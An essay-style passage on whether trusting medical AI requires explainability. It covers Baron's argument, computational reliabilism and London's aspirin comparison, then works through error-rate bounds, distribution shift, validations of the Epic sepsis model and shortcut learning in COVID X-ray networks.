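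Checking matters more with the toxic drug, because the doctor shouldn't treat on the alarm alone. A perfect check lets her treat only the half of flagged patients who are ill, for an average gain of 0.5 × 1 per alarm, minus the loss from checking.

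## The argument that a good record is enough

The doctor could calculate whether to give the mild antibiotic or the toxic drug without knowing how the alarm works. She only needed to know how often its alarms had been correct and how much good or harm each treatment would do. If that is enough to settle when she should act and when she can stop checking, it isn't obvious why she should want an explanation before trusting the alarm.

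### Baron's argument

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, rejects the common claim that people can't properly trust AI unless it is explainable. This claim is supposed to be the reason for wanting explainable systems, and governments act on it. For example, the Australian government's 2024 policy on its own use of AI treats low public trust as an obstacle and recommends explainability as a way to raise it (discussed by Baron in the ABC radio interview *AI, reliability and trust*, 2025).

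His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some kinds of trust involve expecting goodwill or a moral commitment from whoever one trusts. These are the strong kinds, and it is plausible that they require explainability.
2. Strong trust is not appropriate for AI.
3. Moderate kinds of trust, which involve no such expectation, are appropriate for AI.
4. Moderate trust does not require explainability.
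5. So explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust in AI that matter.

In the interview, Baron illustrates strong trust with the example of someone who asks a neighbour to look after his cat. He may expect her to feel some obligation to do so, but that expectation is reasonable only if he has some understanding of why she acts as she does. If she really comes round to read his post, his trust was misplaced, even though she feeds the cat. "Explainability" here means knowing a person's motives, which is very different from tracing a calculation and doesn't require seeing inside her brain.

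Premise 2 rests on the claim that AI systems, at least those in general use today, don't have the kind of mind that goodwill requires. Baron thinks that when people get angry with a car that breaks down and feel it has betrayed them, it is the manufacturer that betrayed them, if anyone did. The premise still allows strong trust in the people behind the software, which is where Sutrop places it.

The conclusion would follow even if premise 1 were false, because if strong trust never suits software, it doesn't matter whether strong trust would need an explanation. The premise is useful mainly because it suggests why the opposite view is so popular, which is that people easily apply to machines an idea about trust that fits neighbours.

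The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. One moderate kind of trust is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something without asking whether to rely on it. Baron argues that, for reliance, a system has to be accurate over a wide variety of cases. Researchers can measure this without examining how the system works, by comparing its outputs with what turns out to be true for patients in America, Australia or Europe. Whether to stop asking questions is partly a decision, which people often make for practical reasons, because endless questioning gets in the way of using the system.

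The argument from practical reasons is weaker than the one from accuracy, because the enthusiast who liked the interface also decided to stop asking questions and found it convenient. If anything makes this attitude reasonable, it is good evidence that the system works well. Baron also relies on that evidence, and adds that most people take this attitude to most of the technology they own.

Nickel describes the other moderate kind of trust, in which a user hands some of her authority to the system and expects it to work as it should. Baron compares handing over authority to giving a lawyer power of attorney, and the expectation to what a driver expects of a car under warranty. A developer can honour a warranty without being able to explain each output, so this kind of trust doesn't seem to need explainability either.

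### A recipe machine in a field

Someone who thinks explanations matter might concede that users needn't be able to explain a system themselves, but argue that relying on it is reasonable only if somebody could. Most drivers can't explain how their cars work, for example, but a mechanic can.

Baron answers with a thought experiment. Someone finds an alien object in a field. It is very good at providing recipes that suit her tastes, and it stays good as she keeps using it. Nobody could explain the device, even in principle. It still seems fine for her to rely on it, because she has used it enough to infer how well it will work in future. Baron accepts that she would find it easier to rely on the device if she knew someone could explain it, but he thinks this makes explainability helpful rather than strictly necessary.

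The example refutes the claim that nobody can reasonably rely on what nobody can explain, since one convincing counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. It doesn't establish how far the same reasoning applies to hospital alarms, because its conditions are unusually favorable. The person in the example eats the dinner the same evening, so she learns within hours whether each recipe was good, and her own taste is the standard. A bad dinner does her little harm, and her tastes probably change slowly.

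The argument that a good record is enough is less convincing for a system that recommends wild mushrooms, or one that gives pension advice that will prove good or bad in thirty years. It is also less convincing for a system that ranks job applicants, because an employer learns how the people she hired turned out but never learns about the people she rejected. In *When Is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't, and a system can build up a record only with verifiable outputs. Infection alarms are fairly easy to verify, since a laboratory result usually arrives within days. Scores for the risk of reoffending are harder to verify, because a judge who keeps a defendant in prison also prevents anyone from finding out whether the score was right.

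The device also fits one moderate kind of trust better than the other. Its finder can stop questioning it, but it is harder to see how she could think that it *ought* to give good recipes, since no manufacturer ever told her what it was for. A hospital alarm's manufacturer has made claims about it, and the hospital can hold the manufacturer to those claims whether or not anyone can explain the weights.

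### Fan's objection and Robertson's reply

Ning Fan replied to Baron in the 2025 article *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis", while Fan thinks that the systems' opacity disqualifies them as objects of trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan believes.

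If an alarm is trustworthy when it can do what its developers said it would do, such as detect 90% of infections, then opacity does not make it less trustworthy. If researchers worked out why the alarm's weights behave as they do, people would understand it better, but the same weights would still produce the same alarms for the same patients. An explanation would matter to trustworthiness in this sense only if the developers had promised one, as when a bank promises to tell applicants why it refused them.

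Opacity might instead disqualify a system by depriving users of evidence that it works. Even if the alarm were excellent, a doctor who had no way of knowing this would be wrong to trust it. This objection is more serious, but Baron's condition partly answers it, since a doctor with a long record to consult does have evidence. Whether she has enough is a matter of degree and will vary from system to system. More testing can reduce a shortage of evidence, so "disqualifies" seems too strong. Robertson's verdict looks right on this point, although someone still has to supply the sound inductive basis, which takes a good deal of work.

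### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers of computer simulation had already tried to describe that work in detail. They started from process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Looking at a table in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. A small child who knows nothing about retinas can still know that there is a cup on the table.

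Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism treats a computer simulation the way reliabilism treats eyesight, as a process whose results we are justified in believing if it is reliable. They offer four sources of evidence for telling reliable simulations from unreliable ones. A program that simulates blood flow through a narrowed artery can illustrate all four.

The first is verification and validation. To verify the program, its developers check that it solves its equations correctly, for example by running it on a straight, rigid tube, for which they can work out the answer by hand. To validate it, they compare its results with measurements from real arteries. The second is robustness analysis, in which they check whether different models agree. If one model treats the artery wall as stiff and another treats it as elastic, and both predict the same drop in pressure, the prediction probably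 doesn't depend on either assumption about the wall. The third is the history of successes and failures, both of the program and of the methods it uses. The fourth is expert knowledge, which specialists use throughout to judge whether the assumptions are sensible and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Each of the four can make a correct result more probable, but none guarantees it.

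In 2021 Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied this theory to medical AI. They argued that opaque algorithms raise fewer problems for justified belief than many people suppose, because doctors can have good evidence of reliability without transparency. They also argued that being justified in believing an algorithm's output does not give doctors permission to act on it. A doctor who is justified in believing that a patient has an infection must still work out what is best for the patient, given factors such as his other illnesses and his wishes. Durán and Pozzi present reliabilism and the demand for transparency as opposing approaches to justifying reliance.

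Durán and Jongsma also make a sceptical argument against transparency. If a second program explains what the first one did, a doctor needs some reason to believe the second one. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly argues, about military systems, that explanations won't solve the problem unless people trust the system and its explanations.

An explanation is sometimes much easier to check than the output it explains, which weakens this argument. If the explanation for an alarm is a potassium reading of 41, the doctor doesn't have to put much trust in it, because she can call the laboratory and ask whether someone misplaced a decimal point.

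Durán's 2025 version of the theory covers algorithms in general but mainly concerns machine learning. He contrasts transparency, in which justification comes from inside the algorithm, with reliabilism, in which it comes from outside. Under reliabilism, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. The signs of reliability come from how people specified, coded, used and maintained it, and include formal methods, performance measures, the experts' competence and the standards of their research field.

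### Do the signs of reliability work for learned systems?

The wider list is sensible because the original four sources of evidence are somewhat weaker for a neural network. The blood-flow program's developers can verify that it solves its equations, but the infection alarm's developers can check only that the training code runs as they intended, because they have no independent statement of the right rule to compare with the one the alarm learned.

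Robustness analysis has a similar weakness. Suppose the developers train ten networks on the same hospital's records and all ten give the same result for a patient. If that hospital's doctors tended to overlook infections in patients with dementia and recorded those patients as healthy, all ten networks may have learned to miss the infections too. Experts can judge whether the records are suitable, but they can't check whether the learned rule's assumptions are sensible, as they could with a model of an artery. Validation against new cases and the history of use still work. Computational reliabilism therefore comes closer to relying on the record alone for learned systems than it does for simulations.

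Judging these signs clearly requires some transparency. An expert deciding whether ten networks provide independent evidence has to know where their training data came from. Someone reading a validation study has to know who the patients were and how the researchers established which of them were ill. But developers can disclose all of this information about how they built and tested the alarm without being able to say what any weight means. Under the theory, opacity that comes from complexity can be excusable, but a company has no such excuse for keeping its test results secret, because that removes the evidence on which the theory depends.

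A philosophical difficulty remains about what the user must know. In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected to theories like Goldman's with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one or that clairvoyance is possible. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but most people who hear the story think he is irrational to hold it. The finder of Baron's device would be in Norman's position if she trusted it on the first evening, but not by the fiftieth, when she has her own evidence that it is reliable.

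So even when a system is reliable, the user needs evidence of that to trust it rationally. Durán and Formanek's sources can provide this evidence if somebody consults them. A doctor will usually have to take the word of the hospital's technical staff, which is reasonable if the staff have checked the evidence. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, from 2024, extends the theory by applying reliabilism to how people form their degrees of confidence in a system, and it allows for a system's trustworthiness to change over time. On this view, a doctor who relies on regular audits can be justified in being 90% confident, while a colleague who reached the same confidence from a sales brochure is not.

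Reliabilists also have to specify which process they mean. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this objection, known as the generality problem, against Goldman in the 1990s. When the alarm sounds for a woman of 84 on a surgical ward at night, the process behind the output can be described as "the alarm", "the alarm applied to people over 80" or "the alarm applied to surgical patients at night". The alarm may be right 90% of the time over all patients and 70% of the time for people over 80. The definition of reliability doesn't determine which figure the doctor ought to use. A sensible doctor would use the narrowest group for which she has decent data, but narrower groups have fewer tested cases, so the problem is at least as much a practical one for hospitals as a philosophical one.

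Some of the criticism comes from outside philosophy. *Response*, a 2026 comment on Durán and Jongsma, argues that they conflate distinct technical concepts, mischaracterise both machine learning and statistical inference, and ignore the established methods of safety-critical fields. The last charge has some force. The phrase "the history of successes and failures" doesn't specify how much of this evidence would be sufficient, and a hospital deciding whether to switch the alarm on would need a number.

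### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine has long relied on unexplained treatments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. London argues that if careful testing justified these treatments, it can also justify using an accurate algorithm.

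He adds that medical explanations have a poor record, since a plausible theory of why something should work can make people slower to find out whether it does. For example, patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The reasoning was sensible and easy to explain, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given either of two of these drugs died at a higher rate than those given a placebo, so the trial was a better guide to treatment than the explanation.

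The comparison with lithium is inexact, though, because doctors lack a different kind of knowledge in each case. A psychiatrist can say why this patient should take lithium. He has bipolar disorder, and in trials people with that disorder had fewer relapses when they took it. But she can't explain how the drug affects his mood. When an opaque alarm sounds, by contrast, the doctor can't say what about this patient set it off.

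London's supporters could answer that the doctor can give a reason, which is that the alarm sounded and half of the patients for whom it sounds have an infection. That is a statistical reason, much like the result of a trial, but it is less substantial. A patient who doubts that he has bipolar disorder can ask for a second opinion on his symptoms, but there is nothing comparable to discuss when a patient doubts the alarm.

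Doctors have a good idea of what could go wrong with lithium, even though its central mechanism is obscure. They know that the kidneys clear it, which other drugs raise its level in the blood, and roughly at what level it becomes poisonous, so they test patients' blood regularly. Developers do not know as much about the weak points of a neural network.

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), Berman Chan objects to London that doctors who can't explain their decisions erode the effective and respectful care they owe patients. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in dire situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose output the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer can check the words a spellchecker underlines. An infection alarm meets the co-pilot condition when there is time to check it with a blood culture. Chan's argument could succeed even if all of Baron's premises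 are true, because Baron asks whether trust requires an explanation, and a doctor might owe her patient an explanation whether or not trust depends on it.

### Human judgement is opaque too

A hospital that rejects an alarm system because its developers can't fully explain it will rely on doctors instead, and nobody can trace the workings of a doctor's brain. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that critics of opaque software often apply a double standard. When a judge gives reasons for a sentence, we accept an account of what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, without asking which neurons fired. Zerilli and his colleagues think it would be unfair to demand more of software than of the judge.

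*AI, Trust, and Teaming* uses the comparison in its defence of opaque military systems. It imagines a system that has been tested across a huge range of conditions and always works as intended. It argues that such a system could earn at least three of the four broad kinds of trust that the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman distinguish. It also describes humans as "fundamentally opaque".

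People are in some ways worse than opaque, because they give false explanations that they believe. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they liked its knit or feel. When the researchers suggested that position might have played a part, nearly all of them denied it.

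Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that the comparison overlooks how people who give reasons for a decision often regulate themselves afterwards so that their later behaviour fits those reasons. Suppose a consultant tells her colleagues that she sent a patient home because his temperature had been normal for 24 hours, when she really did it because the ward was full. If a similar patient comes along next week, she will feel some pressure either to send him home too or to say what is different about him. Her stated reason therefore helps predict her future decisions even if it was a poor description of the original one. Current explanation methods have no such effect on the systems they describe, because adding an explanation to the alarm's output doesn't change its weights.

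Peters is right that this is a real difference in how well people can predict the next decision. Its size depends on how often people live up to what they say, which varies a good deal. Software also has advantages. Unless someone changes it, a network like the one in the infection alarm gives the same score for the same measurements at four in the morning as at noon, which no consultant can promise. If we are willing to consult doctors, whose judgement is also opaque, then opacity alone can't be a decisive objection to software. That doesn't show that opaque software is acceptable, since the hospital still has to find out whether the software or the doctors make fewer serious mistakes.

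### Who answers for the opaque step

Scientists often rely on one another for results they can't check, which has led to a dispute about whether a good record is enough even in the laboratory. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, begins from a widely accepted view of scientific collaboration. A biologist who uses a physicist's measurements often can't assess them. On this view, she needs to trust the physicist, not merely rely on them, and such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable for what they do.

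Essentially opaque AI creates a gap in this arrangement. Suppose a neural network processed the physicist's measurements before they reached the biologist. Koskinen argues that because nobody can fully grasp how the network reached its results, nobody can take the appropriate responsibility for that step. The network can't take responsibility either, so the biologist has nobody to trust for it. She concludes that the best available account of why scientists are entitled to use each other's results doesn't cover science that depends on such systems.

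Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that the argument sets the standard too high. It requires scientists to be able to take *full* responsibility for their research tools, and he denies that trust between scientists requires this. Koskinen answered him, and Peters (2024) responded again in *Living with Uncertainty*. He accepts that science requires trust between agents, but rejects the claim that people can't take appropriate responsibility for a system whose inner workings they don't know. He also accuses Koskinen of overlooking the similarities between human and AI opacity.

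Suppose a laboratory needs to count the cells on 5,000 slides. The scientist in charge compares a neural network's counts with careful hand counts on 200 of the slides and finds an average error of 3%. She then uses the network and publishes its counts along with the error. She can answer for her choice of the network, for the comparison and for how she reported it, but she can't say why the network counted 37 cells on slide 4,812. If an assistant had counted the slides by eye, she couldn't have said why he saw 37 there either, and nobody would have thought she had failed in her responsibilities.

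Peters seems to be right, at least for tasks like counting cells. This view is compatible with Peters's insistence in 2022 that human and artificial opacity differ. The assistant, unlike the network, can for example agree to leave out cells that touch the edge of the slide and then stick to the agreement. But the scientist in charge can answer for the results without such an agreement, provided that she can infer enough about the other 4,800 slides from her 200 hand counts.

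Koskinen's worry has more force where no such comparison is available. In a separate paper from the one about knots, Duede notes that scientists often use deep learning for tasks they understand well but find slow, such as identifying galaxies, and that they can often verify the outputs independently. Opacity does no harm when they can verify the outputs. In other cases scientists treat an output itself as a claim about the world, and we can fairly ask what justifies believing it.

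### Past success as evidence about the next case

Each of these disputes comes back to whether past success is evidence about the next case. Baron needs this premise, and his recipe machine makes it look easy to accept. It supports premise 4, because reliance without an explanation is reasonable only if the record supports a prediction. The four signs of reliability are meant to ensure that it holds, and the scientist with the 5,000 slides depends on it for 4,800 of them.

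Duede argues that a bare induction from past reliability can't by itself justify reliance on deep learning. The recipe machine can be used to show why. Say that its owner has cooked 50 of its recipes and liked them all, and that by chance none of them contained shellfish. Consider these hypotheses:

- A: the machine's recipes suit her taste in everything.
- B: they suit her taste in everything except shellfish, where they are always bad.
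- C: the machine picks recipes at random, and she would like half of them.

If C were true, the chance of 50 good dinners in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion, so the record all but rules C out. Her machine is no fluke. But A and B both predict 50 good dinners with certainty. By Bayes's rule,

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B) × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

and the last fraction is 1/1. However likely she thought A was compared with B before she cooked anything, she should think it exactly as likely now. On the 51st evening the machine suggests prawns, and 50 successes tell her nothing about which of the two hypotheses is true.

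She would hardly worry with a human cook, because she knows a lot about how people's tastes are related and would be surprised if a cook who understood her so well was hopeless with prawns. Psychiatrists likewise know a fair amount about how human bodies differ and which differences matter for lithium. Both she and the psychiatrists combine the record with a rough idea of what could make the next case different, so they are not trusting the record alone.

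The owner of the machine can find out whether shellfish makes a difference by looking inside, which would give her an explanation of sorts, or by trying a few shellfish recipes on an evening when it doesn't matter. Since the second way works, Baron is right that an explanation isn't necessary. But it works only because she thought of shellfish. A neural network may respond to complicated composite features that nobody would think of, so a hospital can test its alarm separately on old and young patients, and on surgical and medical wards, and still miss the combination that matters. How useful the record is to the doctor depends on whether tomorrow's patients resemble yesterday's in the respects the alarm responds to. She can't tell whether they do, even though she can compare their ages and temperatures.

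## What test results show about the next case

Suppose an alarm has handled 300 patients without a mistake. A doctor about to rely on it for the 301st can use a little algebra to work out roughly how low its error rate must be. It is much harder to find out whether that rate holds for this patient, and two well-known failures of medical software show how easily it may not.

### How much a clean record proves

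Let e be the system's true error rate, the share of cases it would get wrong in the long run. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − e. If the cases are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A bad system can have a lucky run, but the longer the run lasts, the less plausible luck becomes. By convention, the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

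(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so −ne ≈ −3 and

e ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 cases without an error, the doctor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 cases without an error. A hospital that sees 1,000 suitable patients a month would take two and a half years to collect them, and a single error would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases.

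Strictly, "95% confident" means that the method gives a true bound at least 95% of the time, not that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being true. The difference is small here, because someone who starts out thinking that every error rate is equally likely, and then updates on the clean record by Bayes's rule, gets nearly the same number.

The infection alarm caught 90 of the 100 ill patients in its test set. The margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is about 2√(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is six percentage points, so the alarm's true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The other 900 patients weren't ill, so they don't affect this estimate.

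The cases also have to be independent, and in hospitals they often aren't. Some alarms calculate a new score for every patient every 15 minutes. If 300 correct scores came from 30 patients, and each patient's scores tend to be all correct or all wrong, the record is closer to 30 cases than to 300 and supports an error rate below about 10%.

### Which patients the figure describes

Suppose developers test a system on 10,000 people and it is correct for 9,500 of them, or 95%. Suppose also that 500 of the 10,000 have dementia, and that the system is correct for only 250 of these, no better than a coin toss. The other 250 errors fall among the 9,500 people without dementia, so the system is correct for 97.4% of them. The 95% figure is accurate for the whole group, but a doctor on a dementia ward who relied on it would greatly overestimate how often the system is correct for their patients.

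She would do better to use the figure for people with dementia, if anyone has calculated it. But her patient is also 84, diabetic and just out of surgery, and each of these facts could matter. This is the generality problem again, and it is hard to escape because a group that resembles the patient more closely contains fewer test cases, which makes its error rate less certain. Ten yes-or-no features divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 has about ten people in each. Even if the system was right about all ten people who share the patient's features, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26% (the approximation 3/n is a little too high for so few cases).

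*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Lauren Oakden-Rayner's team of a neural network for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The team measured the network's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The AUROC was 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 on X-rays that didn't. Patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already, so the network did better on patients who had less need for it.

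### The same alarm on another ward

A system's usefulness can also change when every group of patients is as easy to classify as before, as it did when the infection alarm moved to a ward with fewer ill patients. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by nine, because an ill patient is nine times as likely as a healthy one to set it off (90% against 10%). On the original ward, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a 50% chance of illness. On the new ward, where only 10 in 1,000 patients are ill, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so an alarm is right in 9 of 108 cases, about 8%.

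Because the multiplier is the same on both wards, a doctor who knows it and roughly how common the infection is on her own ward can work out how likely a patient there is to have the infection when the alarm goes off.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is now used on. The mildest kind is a change only in how common the illness is, because the doctor can correct for it. Correcting is harder when the patients are older than those in the records, take different drugs, or have their blood tested on a new machine, since any of these can change the multiplier itself.

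### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals adopted. By 2021, over half of US hospitals and health systems were using the company's patient-record software. That year Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the alarm, which is a test on patients whose data Epic had not used to develop it.

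A retrospective study tested a sepsis-prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the cut-off the study examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). A flagged patient therefore had a 12% chance of having sepsis (843 of 6,971). The alerts are supposed to help patients whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in good time, and only 183 of the 843 cases fit that description.

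According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the developers had trained the model partly to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A test can count an alarm as a success even if it helps nobody because the antibiotics are already on their way.

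*Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that such figures depend strongly on how a case is defined and on the share of patients who have sepsis. This helps explain why results differed so much at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests of the model.

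These problems also arise with models simpler than neural networks. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the toy formula with weights for fever and pulse. Doctors couldn't see how it worked mainly because Epic owned it and didn't publish it.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than the first, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while it was in use. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The more opaque version did better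 at every site, although the local adjustment may explain part of the difference.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's cut-off so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Patients with sepsis | Score needed for an alarm | Patients without sepsis who set it off | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
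| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made Michigan's alarms right more often. They were right less often because patients without sepsis set off the alarm about four times as frequently. An alarm multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5 at Michigan and by 15 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were more complicated and developed sepsis later in their stay, when it is harder to predict. A doctor's experience with the product at MetroHealth would mislead her if she moved to Michigan and used the same product there.

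The figure of 60% makes the alarm look a little better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if a blood count wasn't yet available, and so left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught to about 42%, though hardly any alarm could have warned of some of these cases in time. The researchers also didn't look at whether the alarm saved lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

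### X-ray models that recognised where the picture came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups announced neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks were detecting something else (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). X-rays of COVID patients were scarce, so researchers had taken them from one collection and the X-rays of people without COVID from another. Any consistent difference between the collections would then separate the two groups perfectly. In its announcement, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, called this worst-case confounding, which lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about disease.

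To test their suspicion, they trained networks of the same kind on similar data. They used 408 COVID X-rays from an online repository, which had gathered them largely from figures in scientific papers, and about 112,000 other X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The networks did very well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers found a similar drop when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

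Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a COVID image and a non-COVID image and ran both through the network again. The predicted odds of COVID for the non-COVID image rose about a millionfold. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size produced much smaller changes, with few exceptions, so the letter was responsible. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because the COVID patients in the training data tended to sit or stand in a slightly different position.

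This is shortcut learning, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as relying on an easily available cue that predicts the answer without representing the intended clinical relation, and failing when someone removes or reverses the cue or uses the system elsewhere. The best evidence of it comes from changing the cue and leaving the rest of the picture alone, as in the experiment with the letters. A misleading correlation in the training data isn't enough to show shortcut learning, since the model might not use it, and neither is being able to work out the hospital from the numbers inside the network.

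Patients probably suffered little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals diagnosed COVID with laboratory tests.

Newer models still have this problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. They added one disease at a time to X-rays with no abnormal findings and ran the edited images through several current models, including foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for many purposes. In every model, adding one disease also raised the scores for others. Even Ark+, the model least prone to this, raised its scores for every other disease when the editor added a lung mass. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the editor often enlarged the heart as well, which the researchers hadn't requested, but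 an enlarged heart doesn't explain a higher score for a hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real and edited images together. On X-rays from outside hospitals, its AUROC was higher for five of six diseases than that of a similar model trained only on real images. But the new model tended to underrate a disease when another was present, because each edited image contained only one added disease. This is a problem in hospitals, where many patients have two diseases.

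### Testing in more places, and testing forwards

Testing a system on patients from other hospitals before relying on it can reveal flaws, as it did with the Epic model and the COVID networks. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a system can pass an external test by using a shortcut that also happens to work at the new hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID everywhere, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, as many can, will score better than chance at every hospital without detecting any lung disease. Even a system that has passed tests at many hospitals may fail at the doctor's own. Ben Van Calster and colleagues titled a 2023 article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and the four rows of the sepsis table support that claim.

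A prospective test follows new patients from the day it starts, so nobody can choose the data after seeing the outcomes. It also shows how the system handles late laboratory results and missing values. But an alarm already in use can affect its own test results. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the standard definition of a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, although sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version was introduced.

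A randomised trial compares patients whose doctors see the alarm with patients whose doctors don't, and only this kind of comparison shows directly whether the alarm helps patients. In a trial at MetroHealth, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when a sepsis warning went to both their clinicians and a pharmacist. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's involvement together, so a hospital that buys the software without involving its pharmacists can't count on the same result. Trials also take time, and the developer may be selling a different version by the time one ends.

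In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem partly because it can stop systems from working in new settings, and that models designed to be interpretable are the most promising answer. The evidence on simplicity alone is discouraging. Epic's first model had a simple form and performed poorly in new settings. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on the COVID images and found the same drop in performance. But the people using these models could not interpret them, because Epic's was secret and the regression used 1,024 features produced by a neural network. The two cases therefore don't test Grote's proposal, which is that someone who can read a model may notice that it uses the letter in the corner of the image before a hospital relies on the model.

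### Figures for groups, and for single patients

Developers can report results separately for old and young patients, men and women, or medical and surgical wards, but only for groups they have thought of. Wong and colleagues did so by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which the sepsis model was clearly worse once they allowed for how common sepsis was. Dividing patients this way soon produces small groups, which make the results less precise. Michigan had 32 Asian patients with sepsis, so a sensitivity of 60% for that group would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The labels can also be wrong. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays that an automatic procedure had marked as having no chest drain, three had one.

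A system can give each patient a probability of illness instead of a plain alarm. The probabilities are calibrated if, among all the patients who get a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out to be ill. The doctor can use a calibrated probability directly in her treatment rule. With the mild antibiotic she should treat above 20%, so she should treat a patient with a calibrated 30%. If only 10% of the patients given 30% are ill, each treatment loses 0.5 on average (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1), and she would do better to ignore the system.

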